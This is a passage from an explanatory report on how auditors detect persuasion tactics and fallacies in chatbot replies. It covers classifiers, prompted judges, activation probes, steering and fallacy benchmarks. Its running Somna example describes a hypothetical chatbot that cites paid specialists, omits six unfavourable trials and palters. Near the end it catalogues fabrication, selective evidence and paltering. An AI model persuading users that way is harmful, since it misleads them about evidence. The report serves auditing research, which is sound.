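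Later systems learned their own features. The biggest change came with encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, language models that turn a passage into numbers representing its words in context. Researchers fine-tune an encoder by continuing its training on a smaller set of labelled examples.

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) compares several generations of systems on UKP, a collection of over 25,000 sentences from online comments on eight disputed topics, such as nuclear energy and school uniforms. The systems classify each sentence as arguing for a position, arguing against it or making no argument.

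| System | F1 on UKP |
|---|---|
| LSTM, an earlier type of neural network | 0.43 |
| BERT | 0.58 |
| BERT combined with ChatGPT-4 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted, with no training on the task | 0.77 |

The gap is smaller on Args.me, a collection from debate websites where every item is either for or against. BERT reached 85.3% accuracy there, and GPT-5.2 reached 91.9%.

Fine-tuning requires labelled examples, and these are scarce for tactics. Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, got round the shortage by generating their own. They had pairs of language-model agents debate 146 controversial topics, with instructions to use or avoid one of four strategies:

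- **Causal:** explains or predicts the consequences of an action.
- **Empirical:** offers statistics, examples, illustrations, anecdotes or citations.
- **Emotional:** uses impassioned or provocative language.
- **Moral:** appeals to right and wrong, justice or duty.

Another agent checked each argument and could send it back for revision up to twice. This process produced 11,420 arguments averaging 63 words. GPT-4o then rated every argument for all four strategies five times, each time in the role of a different invented American with a specified age, sex, race, education and political affiliation. Ji and colleagues averaged the ratings and trained RoBERTa, a much smaller model, to predict them.

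They also collected human ratings for some of the arguments. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores rank the arguments identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

| Strategy | RoBERTa and GPT-4o | RoBERTa and humans | GPT-4o and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Empirical | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Emotional | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
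| Moral | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

RoBERTa reproduces GPT-4o's ratings closely and agrees with people about as well as GPT-4o does, so it is a good, cheap substitute for GPT-4o but not an independent check on it. If GPT-4o tends to mislabel a certain kind of sentence as a moral appeal, RoBERTa has probably learned to do the same.

The classifier generalized well to new topics. After training on political debates alone, RoBERTa's ratings still correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.85 or above on non-political ones. It generalized less well to other kinds of text. In a collection of charity appeals, messages that people had labelled as logical appeals scored only 0.05 higher than other messages on the causal scale, which runs from 0 to 1. In US presidential debates, by contrast, slippery slope arguments scored 0.41 higher than other examples. Ji and colleagues conclude that the classifier works best on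 formal, debate-like arguments. Their outside tests did not include everyday chatbot advice, so an auditor would need to test it there before relying on it.

The high score for slippery slopes is correct, because they involve causal reasoning. But the causal label, like "logical appeal", does not show whether the reasoning is sound. In the Somna reply, the specialists and the trials would both count as empirical under these definitions, and the phone might too, as an illustration. To tell the three apart, an auditor would need a different label set and new training data.

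It can also be hard to see why a fine-tuned encoder gave a particular score. Gong and colleagues argue that more transparent systems, such as their own, give up less predictive performance than researchers often assume.

### Prompted judges

A judge needs no training data, so an auditor can change the label set by editing the prompt. The quality of the labels then depends heavily on the wording. Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado (2026), in *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods*, publish a complete prompt for classifying how a passage gets from its support to its claim. The options are inference, analogy, contradiction, case analysis and none. An audit of tactics could borrow several of its features:

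- **Definitions that cover borderline cases.** For example, conceding a point before arguing past it ("Of course X, but Y") does not count as contradiction.
- **A "none" option with its own rule.** The judge should choose it when no category fits. If the judge is merely unsure which category fits, it should pick the best one and report low confidence.
- **One dominant label.** This is the move without which the passage would no longer establish its claim. Any other moves that do real work go in a separate list.
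- **Analysis before labelling.** The judge first states the claim, the support and the connection between them, in one sentence each.
- **A shuffled list.** The four main categories appear in a random order each time, so that their position cannot influence the result.

The prompt has the judge restate the claim in its own words. The judge should also quote the exact words that justify the label, so that a program can confirm they occur in the reply. A paraphrase can change the argument. For example, if the judge summarised the third Somna span as "clinical trials show that Somna works", it would omit the number four, which is a clue that there may have been other trials.

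The "none" option matters because many passages contain no argument and would otherwise receive a false label. Soares de Lima and colleagues applied their prompt to 1,126 passages, and "none" was the most common label for 10.8% of the legal excerpts but only 0.5% of the mathematical proofs. Many of the legal excerpts stated a rule or reported what one side had said without drawing a conclusion.

Pietroń and colleagues gave their judges a "no argument" choice on UKP, but the most common error was still to label a neutral sentence as an argument. They suggest that asking a model to look for arguments may lead it to read too much into the text. In an audit, the same tendency would inflate the count of the tactics the prompt describes.

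A single dominant label works best when the spans are short. *R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels whole speeches from competitive debates, so its judge assigns each speech a set of schemes chosen from seven of Walton's. A second judge then grades each scheme as poor, general, good or excellent, partly by whether the speech deals with the critical questions. Separating these steps is sensible, because a judge that labels and grades at once may call an argument "expert opinion" only when it finds the expert convincing.

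The labels can be fairly stable. Soares de Lima and colleagues ran three models from different developers three times each on every passage. Each model gave the same label in all three runs for 81% to 89% of passages, and the three models agreed on 79%. The paper notes that models trained on similar data can agree and still be wrong.

One test compared the model judges' labels with those of legal experts, which the models never saw. Some court arguments cite an earlier case as an authority, while others cite one to show that it differs from the present case. The two kinds look similar, but only the second depends on a comparison. The model judges chose "analogy" for 11 of the 22 arguments that distinguished an earlier case and for 4 of the 79 that cited one as an authority. They were responding to more than vocabulary, though they missed half of the comparisons.

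Stable labels can also be too coarse. The judges classified 94% of the everyday arguments as inference. An auditor who used these categories on the Somna reply would probably get "inference" for both the specialists and the trials.

Pietroń and colleagues give the most detailed figures on how well judges match human labels. An earlier version of the study (Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues, 2025) used samples of 200 items from each part of the two collections, and GPT-4o did best overall. The 2026 version used larger samples and newer models. GPT-5.2, since superseded by OpenAI, had an average accuracy of 78.0% on UKP, where guessing would give about 33%, and 91.9% on Args.me, where guessing would give 50%. Distinguishing "for" from "against" is much simpler than choosing among 40 persuasion techniques, so an auditor should expect lower scores for tactics.

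The study also tested ways to improve a judge:

- **Answer format.** On average, prompts that asked for a verbal label, such as "Against", worked better than prompts that asked for a single letter.
- **Voting.** Asking the same question in four different wordings and taking the most common answer helped nearly every model. With the model's stated certainty as a tie-breaker, accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points on UKP and 2.8 on Args.me. Voting took gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to 82.1% on UKP, above GPT-5.2's 80.4% with the same method.
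- **Step-by-step reasoning.** Asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason in steps raised its accuracy on UKP from 72.5% to 76.8% but lowered it on Args.me from 80.8% to 76.6%. A version of the same model that had been through further training with the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 improved on both, to 75.9% and 84.4%.

*Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which reasoning models classified fallacies better than other models. Training a model to reason seems to help more reliably than asking an ordinary model to write out its reasoning.

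A judge's stated confidence is a weak guide to whether its label is right. When Pietroń and colleagues weighted every vote by the model's certainty, the gain on UKP fell to 2.4 points. In Soares de Lima and colleagues' study, the judges gave the maximum confidence rating to 93% of their "inference" labels. An auditor who sent only low-confidence labels to a human reviewer would therefore send very few. Disagreement between differently worded prompts is probably a better signal.

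### Probes

Classifiers and judges both work from text. A probe works from activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes each token, which is a word or part of a word. At each layer of the network, a token has its own list of these numbers, called a vector. The probe converts one such vector into a probability for each label:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the activation vector, W is a table of weights with one row for each label, and b is a list with one adjustment per label. Multiplying W by h and adding b gives each label a score. The softmax function raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total of the results to give probabilities that add up to 1. If the sentence about sleep specialists scored 1.0 for logic, 0.5 for emotion and 2.0 for credibility, the probabilities would be about 0.23, 0.14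 and 0.63.

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained a probe with those three labels (logical, emotional and credibility appeals). They used GPT-4o to write conversations in which one character tries to persuade another, with roughly 100 examples per label. They then ran the conversations through Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and extracted its activations from near the end of the network. Training adjusted only W and b, not Llama's weights, to make the correct label more probable.

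Llama-3.2-3B's activation vectors have 3,072 entries, so a probe with three labels is small, with 9,219 parameters to learn. But that is still about 30 per training example, enough for the probe to fit its training data by chance, so testing it on different material is essential.

For that test, Jaipersaud and colleagues used conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. They had no reliable labels for the persuasion strategies (GPT-4 and a human annotator had a kappa of only 0.33), so they did not report accuracy. Instead, they used a stronger model, GPT-4.1-Nano, as a reference. At each turn, they calculated the average probability that the probe and GPT-4.1-Nano each gave to every appeal, then measured the distance between the two sets of averages. They did the same for Llama when they prompted it to name the strategy.

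On most turns, the probe was closer to GPT-4.1-Nano than the prompted Llama was. Credibility appeals dominated under all three methods, as they did in the original analysis of the conversations.

This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than an accuracy score. A probe that swapped the labels of a logical appeal and a credibility appeal would be wrong about both messages but still have exactly the right averages. The baseline was a prompt to the same small model, so the comparison does not show that probes beat a strong judge. GPT-4.1-Nano also makes mistakes, such as finding mostly emotional appeals in the first three turns, which are largely greetings.

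The probe also handles greetings poorly. Its probabilities for logic, emotion and credibility must add up to 1, and it has no "none" label, so it labels every "hello" as some mix of the three. It would do the same with the apology in the Somna reply. In one charity conversation that the researchers examined, the probability of a credibility appeal peaked at three turns where the persuader made one, but it was also moderately high before turn 10, when there had been no clear credibility appeal.

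A companion probe, trained to detect whether persuasion had succeeded, made a similar mistake. When one person refused to donate, the estimated probability of success correctly fell sharply, but it rose when the conversation ended with "Have a nice day!" The probe had apparently learned to associate friendliness with agreement. A probe for tactics could make the same kind of error, for example by classifying any polite sentence as flattery.

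The main practical advantage of probes is speed. In Jaipersaud and colleagues' timings, the probes ran much faster than prompting, and the gap widened when they analysed every turn or token instead of whole conversations. But the timings apply only when the activations already exist, as they do when a developer probes its own model while it writes a reply. In the study, people or other models had written the conversations, so Llama had to process them first, which takes extra computation. Many probes can then use the same activations, whereas a judge needs a new run for each question.

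Llama was a proxy, reading text it had not written. Jaipersaud and colleagues chose this setup for convenience and expect probes to be most useful on the model doing the persuading. A proxy receives the same text as any other reader, so its activations contain no evidence about how the writer produced it. If Llama read the Somna reply, a probe might detect the appeal to trials quickly and with little compute, but it could not show whether the model that wrote the reply had information about the other six.

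### What a model's own activations could show

Activations from the model that wrote the reply might help answer that question. If they contained a clear trace of the unfavourable trials while the model was describing the favourable ones, the omission would look more like selection than ignorance. The activations might also show whether the model became less confident in its claim when it apologised, or whether a hedge such as "may help some people" matched real uncertainty. The text alone cannot settle these points, because a model could produce the same words in either case.

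To use activations this way, researchers would first need examples in which they knew what information the model had. For example, they could show a model all ten trials in one set of conversations and only the four favourable ones in another, then train a probe to tell the two sets apart. Even a successful probe would not show whether the information it detected influenced the reply. A model might represent the unfavourable trials but leave them out for an unrelated reason, such as a request to be brief.

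Recent work suggests that this second question is harder. *The Culture Within* (2026) studied models' decisions to resist in tests of cultural reasoning, using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few potentially interpretable features. The study scored predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of resistance gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Llama, the best single feature scored 0.62, all the active features together 0.72, and a probe on the full activations 0.78. In Gemma, the figures were 0.66, 0.79 and 0.83. Qwen was the only model in which a few features carried most of the signal, and experiments that altered features there found that they predicted the response far better than they controlled it.

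It is also uncertain what such features represent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated them on easily recognised patterns in text, and that whether they capture anything deeper is still an open question. A feature that responds only to the word "specialists" would be much less useful to an auditor than one that responds to an appeal to authority in any wording.

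Steering is a more direct way to test whether an internal pattern affects what a model writes. Researchers add or subtract a pattern of activations while the model is producing text and see what changes. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) considers steering as a remedy for models' overuse of epanorthosis, or emphatic self-correction, as in "useful, no, essential". The proposal is to take the average activations for emphatic sentences, subtract the average for their plain paraphrases, and use the difference as a direction to suppress. The paper presents this as possible in principle, but warns that the direction might be entangled with desirable behaviour, which suppression could also remove.

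Researchers could try the same method on flattery. If subtracting a "praise" direction removed the thanks from the Somna reply and left the rest intact, that would be good evidence that the direction controlled the praise. If the model also became less willing to admit a mistake, the direction would be a poor basis for detecting or removing flattery.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) studies the reverse process, in which persuasive text makes a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. It attributes the change to a few attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier words the model draws on. Researchers can therefore sometimes locate a rhetorical effect inside a model, but the mechanisms models use to produce persuasive text may differ from those involved in responding to it.

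All of this requires access to the model's internals, which researchers have for open models such as Llama and Qwen. When outside auditors can reach a commercial chatbot only through its website or programming interface, they have to work from the text, with a trained classifier, a judge or a proxy.

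## Telling a fallacy from a sound argument of the same form

Sound and unsound arguments can share a scheme, so an auditor who has labelled an argument's scheme still has to check whether the argument is sound. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023), in *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, give two examples of attacks on a person's character. In one, Steve has cheated in several exams, so we should doubt his claim that someone else copied from him. In the other, a chief executive had a drink-driving conviction at college, so we should doubt the company's sales report. Both arguments use past misconduct as a reason for doubt, but only Steve's record has much to do with the claim in question.

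### Sound twins for two Somna moves

Each of the first two moves in the Somna reply has a sound counterpart, an argument with the same scheme that passes the critical question the original fails.

| | (a) Expert opinion | (b) Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound version | "Sleep specialists recommend Somna." The manufacturer pays them. | The body needs recharging every night, like a phone, so Somna will help. |
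| Sound twin | "Sleep specialists recommend Somna." They are independent. | Somna has the same active ingredient, at the same dose, as a pill known to improve sleep, so Somna should help too. |
| Question that separates them | Is the expert honest and reliable? | Are the two cases alike in the respects that matter? |
| Outside knowledge needed | Who the specialists are and who pays them | What Somna contains and how the pill works |

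The two versions of (a) have exactly the same wording. A detector that sees only the reply must therefore give them the same label, however capable it is. (The sound twin also assumes a better trial record than Somna has, since independent specialists would be unlikely to recommend it on four good results out of ten.)

More detail in the reply would help, but that detail could be wrong. For example, one of Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence's unsound arguments begins with the premise that Stephen Hawking was an expert on AI, followed by his warning that AI could end the human race. The wording is fine, so a reader has to know that Hawking was a physicist to see the problem.

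An auditor can reject the phone comparison using common knowledge, but needs to know some pharmacology to accept the sound analogy of the same form. An auditor working from the text alone can sometimes refute an analogy but can seldom confirm one.

### An early test with fourteen arguments

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence wrote one sound and one fallacious argument for each of seven schemes. The sound counterpart to the Hawking argument cites a professor of virology on how viruses spread. They tested GPT-4 and a RoBERTa classifier trained on Reddit comments and US presidential debates.

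On ordinary test data, RoBERTa was much better than GPT-4 at deciding whether a passage was fallacious, with a macro F1 of 79.6 out of 100 against 51.1. GPT-4 did better on the paired arguments, getting both members right in five of the seven pairs, while RoBERTa did so in only one. When the models had to name the type of fallacy or answer "none", GPT-4 got only two pairs right and RoBERTa three.

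Fourteen arguments are too few to rank detectors, and both models are now old. But the reversal suggested that a good benchmark score might depend on something other than judging whether an argument is sound.

### What benchmarks count as valid

Singh and colleagues investigated that possibility in September 2026. They distinguish two tasks for a fallacy detector, detection (deciding whether an argument is fallacious) and classification (naming the fallacy). A benchmark measures detection partly by the false-positive rate on its "valid" or "none" class, so the result depends on what that class contains.

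Fallacy benchmarks usually define their valid class by the absence of a fallacy. *A Dataset of News Comments with Common Logical Fallacies* (Yeh, Wan and Huang, 2024) presents CoCoLoFa, which contains 7,706 comments that crowd workers wrote about 648 news articles. Its valid class consists of comments the workers wrote when asked not to write a fallacy. Other benchmarks use forum comments that annotators did not mark as fallacious.

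Two annotators examined 183 items from the valid classes of four benchmarks. They looked for scheme-matched arguments, which are sound arguments that use the same scheme as one of the fallacies.

| Benchmark | Items examined | Scheme-matched | Other arguments | Not arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa | 30 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Reddit comments | 30 | 1 | 17 | 12 |
| MAFALDA | 63 | 1 | 29 | 33 |
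| Argotario | 60 | 0 | 21 | 39 |

Only three items qualified. Singh and colleagues also picked 25 promising candidates by hand, and the annotators accepted 10. The annotators' kappa was 0.74 across the three categories, but they agreed less often on which items were scheme-matched. The exact count is therefore uncertain, though the shortage is clear.

A detector could therefore score well on these benchmarks by flagging every appeal to authority, since the valid class contains almost no sound ones.

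Singh and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a recent encoder, to assign one of the eight fallacy types or "none". When it got a fallacy wrong in CoCoLoFa's own test set, it chose "none" 76.9% of the time and another fallacy type 23.1% of the time. It was good at telling the types apart but much worse at detecting that a fallacy was there.

### Matched and wrong-scheme arguments

Singh and colleagues then produced the missing arguments. For each fallacious comment, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two new ones on the same topic, at about the same length and in the same casual tone. The matched argument uses the same scheme soundly, and the wrong-scheme argument uses a different scheme. An invented example shows the design:

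- **Original fallacy:** My yoga teacher says phones ruin your sleep, so keep them out of the bedroom. (Appeal to authority)
- **Matched:** My doctor at the sleep clinic says phones ruin your sleep, so keep them out of the bedroom.
- **Wrong-scheme:** Our district surveyed 900 pupils chosen at random, and most said their phone had woken them that week, so this is a common problem. (Same scheme as hasty generalisation)

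A second model, DeepSeek, removed failed attempts, which left 655 matched and 738 wrong-scheme arguments for CoCoLoFa.

ModernBERT flagged 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's own valid class as fallacious, and 58.9% of the matched arguments. That difference alone proves little, because the classifier might have reacted to a stylistic feature of Gemini's prose, or the new arguments might have been harder to classify.

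The wrong-scheme arguments control for this because they come from the same generator and cover the same topics. A classifier that penalised Gemini's style would treat both sets alike, whereas one that follows the scheme would label the sleep doctor argument an appeal to authority and the survey argument a hasty generalisation.

ModernBERT labelled wrong-scheme arguments with the fallacy corresponding to their own scheme 85.9% of the time, and with the original comment's fallacy 0.4% of the time. Matched arguments received the original fallacy's label 40.9 percentage points more often than wrong-scheme arguments did. Singh and colleagues conclude that the classifier has learned to recognise which scheme an argument uses, but not whether the argument uses it correctly.

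That conclusion is a little too strong, since ModernBERT still passed 41% of the matched arguments. The two sets also differ in more than scheme. Gemini had to make the new scheme recognisable in the wrong-scheme arguments and could change the conclusion, while it had to keep the original conclusion in the matched arguments. This may partly explain why ModernBERT flagged even more of the wrong-scheme arguments (93.5%), but it would not explain why the labels followed the schemes so closely.

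The effect averaged 40.9 points across fallacies, ranging from 10.7 for appeal to nature to 73.1 for the most affected type. The effect may be smallest for appeal to nature because the word "natural" is a strong enough cue that the classifier reacts to it under any scheme.

Unfamiliar data does not seem to be the cause. A classifier that Singh and colleagues trained on Reddit comments and tested on Reddit material flagged 5.7% of the ordinary valid class and 62.0% of the matched arguments.

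### Were the matched arguments really sound?

If Gemini had written subtle fallacies, the classifier would have been right to flag them. Three annotators who had not seen the classifier's output checked 72 matched arguments and accepted 67 (93.1%). The classifier flagged 30 of the 53 accepted CoCoLoFa arguments (56.6%), so counting only accepted arguments hardly changes the result. A separate panel accepted only 77.5% of 40 wrong-scheme arguments, so some of the 93.5% flagged in that set were real fallacies.

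The annotators saw the argument, its scheme and its critical question, but did not check whether the facts in it were true. Gemini was instructed to repair an appeal to authority by replacing the source with a relevant expert and adding the minimum credential, so "my doctor at the sleep clinic" counts as sound whether or not the doctor exists. The classifiers were therefore failing at a task easier than judging the Somna reply, because in their task the answer to the critical question is in the text.

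The study also includes a small check that does not rely on Gemini. Across the audit and the hand search, the annotators found 13 human-written, scheme-matched arguments. ModernBERT flagged 7 of them, compared with 21 of the 110 arguments that used other schemes and 5 of the 85 items that were not arguments.

Singh and colleagues warn that the 58.9% figure does not estimate how often a detector would err in use, because it depends on how Gemini wrote the arguments as well as on the classifier. Their new items cover eight fallacies and come mainly from two sources of comments. They have not shown that adding such arguments to a benchmark or to training data would produce a better detector.

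For audits of chatbots, the direction of the error matters more than its exact size. Chatbots often cite guidelines and professional bodies, so their replies probably contain many more sound appeals to expertise than forum comments do. A detector tested only on leftovers could seriously overcount fallacies in chatbot replies.

### Prompted judges and the yes-or-no question

ModernBERT might have learned this behavior from the benchmark's training data, so Singh and colleagues ran the same items through three language models that had not been trained on that data. The first prompt listed the eight fallacies and asked for one of them or "none". The second asked only whether the argument contains a logical fallacy, yes or no. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, and a negative gap means the judge flagged the matched arguments less often than arguments in the benchmark's own valid class.

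| Detector | Flagged in benchmark's valid class | Flagged among matched arguments | Gap with list of types | Gap with yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 16.6% | 58.9% | +42.3 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | +13.5 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | +12.6 | −33.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | +0.5 | −25.6 |

When given the list of fallacy types, all three judges followed the scheme much as ModernBERT had. They gave the original fallacy's label to matched arguments 25.5 to 45.6 percentage points more often than to wrong-scheme arguments. The effect was weaker in Sonnet 5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

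The yes-or-no prompt reversed the gap for both Claude models and moved Qwen's from near zero to clearly negative. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the other prompt requiring the judge to commit to a type. A sloppy remark such as "politicians never listen to anyone" fits none of the eight types well, so a judge with a list tends to answer "none", while a judge without one can label the remark bad reasoning.

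The reversal reflects better on prompted judges than the paper's title suggests. When asked only about soundness, they passed careful arguments more often than ordinary comments, which is roughly what an auditor would want. GPT-4 also did better on the 2023 pairs with two options than with five. But both kinds of item in the reversal were valid, so it doesn't show how many real fallacies a judge catches with the same prompt; a judge that passed anything well written would produce the same result.

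All three judges also had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may understate what they can do. An auditor could ask about soundness and type in separate prompts, then test the soundness prompt on matched arguments before trusting it.

### Touché 2026

Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a shared task in which teams compete by running their systems on the same data, deliberately included valid arguments that are harder to tell from fallacies. The organisers took Reddit comments and selected sound arguments that resemble a particular fallacy, such as legitimate appeals to authority.

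Teams could work from a lightly edited version, which adds context from the thread, or an "enhanced" one that the organisers had rewritten with knowledge of the correct labels. The official results from Touché (2026) give these macro F1 scores:

| Task | Best score, lightly edited text | Best score, enhanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious or not | 0.807 | 0.957 |
| Which of eight fallacies | 0.859 | 0.991 |

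Scores on the enhanced text are a poor measure of the ability to judge arguments. In the organisers' example, a commenter has had bad luck with two Hondas and calls the brand overrated. The enhanced version adds that every Honda ever made is the same and that two cars are all the proof anyone needs. This rewriting makes the fallacy obvious from the wording, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.884 on the enhanced text.

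The scores on the lightly edited text are more informative. The best detection system wrongly flagged 16.9% of the sound arguments as fallacies, while the organisers' baseline, a prompted language model, wrongly flagged 77%.

The best score was higher for choosing among eight fallacy types than for detection, even though detection offers only two options. The team that led on types scored 0.859 there and 0.751 on detection. This fits Singh and colleagues' argument that recognising a scheme is the easier task. The team that won on detection did worse on types, though partly because more than 20 of its answers were missing or invalid.

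Selecting arguments that resemble fallacies still gives an easier test than writing matched ones. Singh and colleagues ran their CoCoLoFa classifier on Touché's sound arguments and on their own Reddit-based ones. It flagged 26.2% of the Touché arguments and 42.9% of the Reddit-based ones as fallacious, compared with 16.3% of ordinary Reddit comments. When it flagged a Touché argument, it chose the fallacy that the argument was supposed to resemble only 15.1% of the time.

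### Training on near-identical pairs

Better training data might fix the cause of the problem. In counterfactual training, researchers change an example just enough to change its correct label, then train a classifier on both versions. For instance, they might replace "my hairdresser says Somna is safe with my tablets" with "my pharmacist says Somna is safe with my tablets". Most of the words stay the same, so the classifier has to use the source of the claim to label both versions correctly.

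Navyansh Singh, who co-wrote the September study, built counterfactual examples for fallacy detection earlier in 2026. Singh and colleagues describe the bias they found as real and persistent.

This method may teach the classifier to associate the word "hairdresser", but not "pharmacist", with fallacies, so that it flags a hairdresser's sound advice about hair dye. Including pairs in which the same person is a good source on one subject and a poor one on another would reduce this risk. But training on wording can't teach the classifier to distinguish the two versions of the Somna appeal, because their wording is identical.

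### Answering the critical questions

A detector could also check an argument directly against its critical questions. *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering* (Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence, 2025) proposes a two-stage system. The first stage identifies the argument's scheme. The second looks up the critical questions for that scheme and answers each one yes or no. If an answer counts against the argument, the system shows the user which question the argument failed.

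Their worked example argues that gun owners should pass a background check and receive training, because drivers need a licence and must follow safety rules. The second stage asks three questions:

- Do the two cases differ in ways that weaken the comparison? (Yes)
- Is the claim true in the first case, driving? (Yes)
- Is there another similar case in which the claim is false? (No)

The first answer counts against the argument, so the system treats the argument as potential misinformation. That verdict is debatable. A supporter of background checks would say cars and guns are alike in the way that matters, because careless use of either can kill other people. But the system at least shows the user what to dispute, which the label "false analogy" alone would not.

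To train and test the system, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence had a language model write short arguments from templates for 20 schemes. Experts kept 3,566 of the arguments and answered 4,687 critical questions about roughly half of those. The experts agreed only moderately on the answers (kappa = 0.42), so the right answer was often unclear.

The first stage scored an F1 of 99.2 out of 100 on the template arguments but only 1.0 on arguments from broadcast debates. Merging the 20 schemes into eight groups and training on some of the debates raised the debate score to 44.8. Real speakers leave out premises that the templates spell out. One debater said only that "we need to make sure that we embed the successes that we have had" and that there was still work to do. Experts classified this as an argument from waste, which holds that stopping now would waste past effort. When the first stage picks the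 wrong scheme, the second stage applies the wrong questions to the argument.

The second stage scored as follows, with and without background evidence that the experts had collected.

| Model | F1 without evidence | F1 with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, prompted | 28.7 | 34.6 |

GPT-4 answered yes to 53.3% of the questions whose correct answer was no. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence describe this as a tendency to accept most information as valid. A judge with the same tendency would accept many bad arguments, which is the opposite of the error Singh and colleagues found.

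### Generating the questions

A model can also write critical questions and leave the answers to a person. Calvo Figueras and Agerri proposed this in *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), partly because a model that classifies arguments or answers questions encourages people to treat its output as the truth. The model can tailor its questions to the argument. If someone says they skipped sunscreen yesterday and were fine, the model might ask whether today's weather will be similar.

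*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025), by the same researchers, presents a dataset of 220 passages from real debates and online discussions, with 4,976 questions about them. Journalists and fact-checkers marked a question as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, and about 61% of the questions qualified. The rest were unlikely to challenge anything or were invalid, for example because they would fit any text or introduced ideas that weren't in the passage. Agreement between annotators had a kappa of 0.54.

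Language models were poor at identifying useful questions. When they applied the annotators' guidelines directly, their agreement with human labels was at most a kappa of 0.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.57 when it could match each new question to one that people had already labelled, but an auditor of new chatbot replies would have no labelled questions to match against.

Favero and colleagues found the same weakness while winning a 2025 competition on this dataset. One small model wrote eight questions per passage and another picked three. In their development tests, 59.3% of the picked questions were useful, compared with 55.9% when the picks were random. A perfect selector would have reached 93.5%, so the eight questions nearly always included enough good ones. Their best entry scored 67.6% in the competition after human marking.

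In their results, naming Walton's schemes in the prompt made little difference on its own, with 56.5% of the selected questions useful compared with 57.7% without the schemes. Pooling questions from both prompts raised the figure to 62.4%. Each prompt seems to produce useful questions that the other misses.

Questions can help a model label fallacies too. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, had a model write a counterargument, write an explanation and state the argument's goal. The model then turned each into a question and considered all three before choosing a label. GPT-4's macro F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.37 on LOGIC and from 0.11 to 0.71 on a set of climate articles.

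These gains are large, but they were measured by having models name fallacies on existing benchmarks. LOGIC has no class for valid arguments, and the other sets were not designed to include matched arguments. The extra questions may therefore have improved scheme recognition more than judgement. Questions based on counterarguments, which most resemble critical questions, helped less than those based on explanations or goals.

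### What the questions leave open

The answers to some good questions about an argument depend on facts that aren't in the prompt. In Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence's tests, the best model, even when given the experts' evidence, was wrong more often than right on two of the three questions about analogies: whether differences weaken the comparison, and whether a similar case has a different outcome. They suggest that answering these questions depends on finding better evidence, because the argument seldom mentions the relevant differences or the similar case.

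Other questions remain open even when the facts are known. People can agree on all the facts about cars and guns, for example, and still disagree about whether the comparison is fair. The model also did badly on one question about arguments from example and struggled with one about arguments from waste. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence describe both questions as highly subjective.

The system can answer only yes or no, which hides this uncertainty. The experts who labelled the data could also choose "I'm not sure". An auditor would do better to allow three results for each critical question: the argument passes, it fails, or the available information does not settle the matter.

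The Somna appeal to specialists would get the third result, because the reply never names the specialists and so even a judge with a search engine could not investigate their funding. The auditor does not know enough to call the appeal a fallacy, but passing it would reward the model for being vague. The auditor can fairly record that the reply gives its reader no way to check the source.

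## Detecting selective, distorted and invented evidence

To detect selective evidence, an auditor has to know what else the model could have cited, because the reply won't show what was omitted, such as the six Somna trials.

### Four faults

Replies can mislead about evidence in several ways, and each calls for a different kind of outside material.

| Fault | Somna variant | What the auditor needs |
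|---|---|---|
| **Fabrication:** citing evidence that does not exist | "A fifth trial, of 600 nurses, found the same." There was no such trial. | A search for the trial |
| **Misrepresentation:** distorting what a real source found | "People also slept better in a fifth trial." That trial was inconclusive. | The text of the trial |
| **Selective evidence:** omitting known evidence against the claim | Four favourable trials, with no mention of the other six | The other trials |
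| **Paltering:** using true statements to create a false impression | The user asks whether any trial found no benefit, and the model answers, "No trial has found Somna unsafe." | The other trials, and a view of what the user will infer |

Fabrication and misrepresentation can be hard to tell apart in open conversation. A fixed evidence set, like the one in the courtroom study *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, makes this easier.

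Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, distinguish paltering from two other forms of deception. Lying by commission is making a false statement, and lying by omission is staying silent and leaving a mistaken belief uncorrected. A palterer misleads by saying something true. In their example, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate. While negotiating with her, the recruiter mentions receiving more than 100 CVs and interviewing the ten strongest applicants, so she infers that she has serious rivals.

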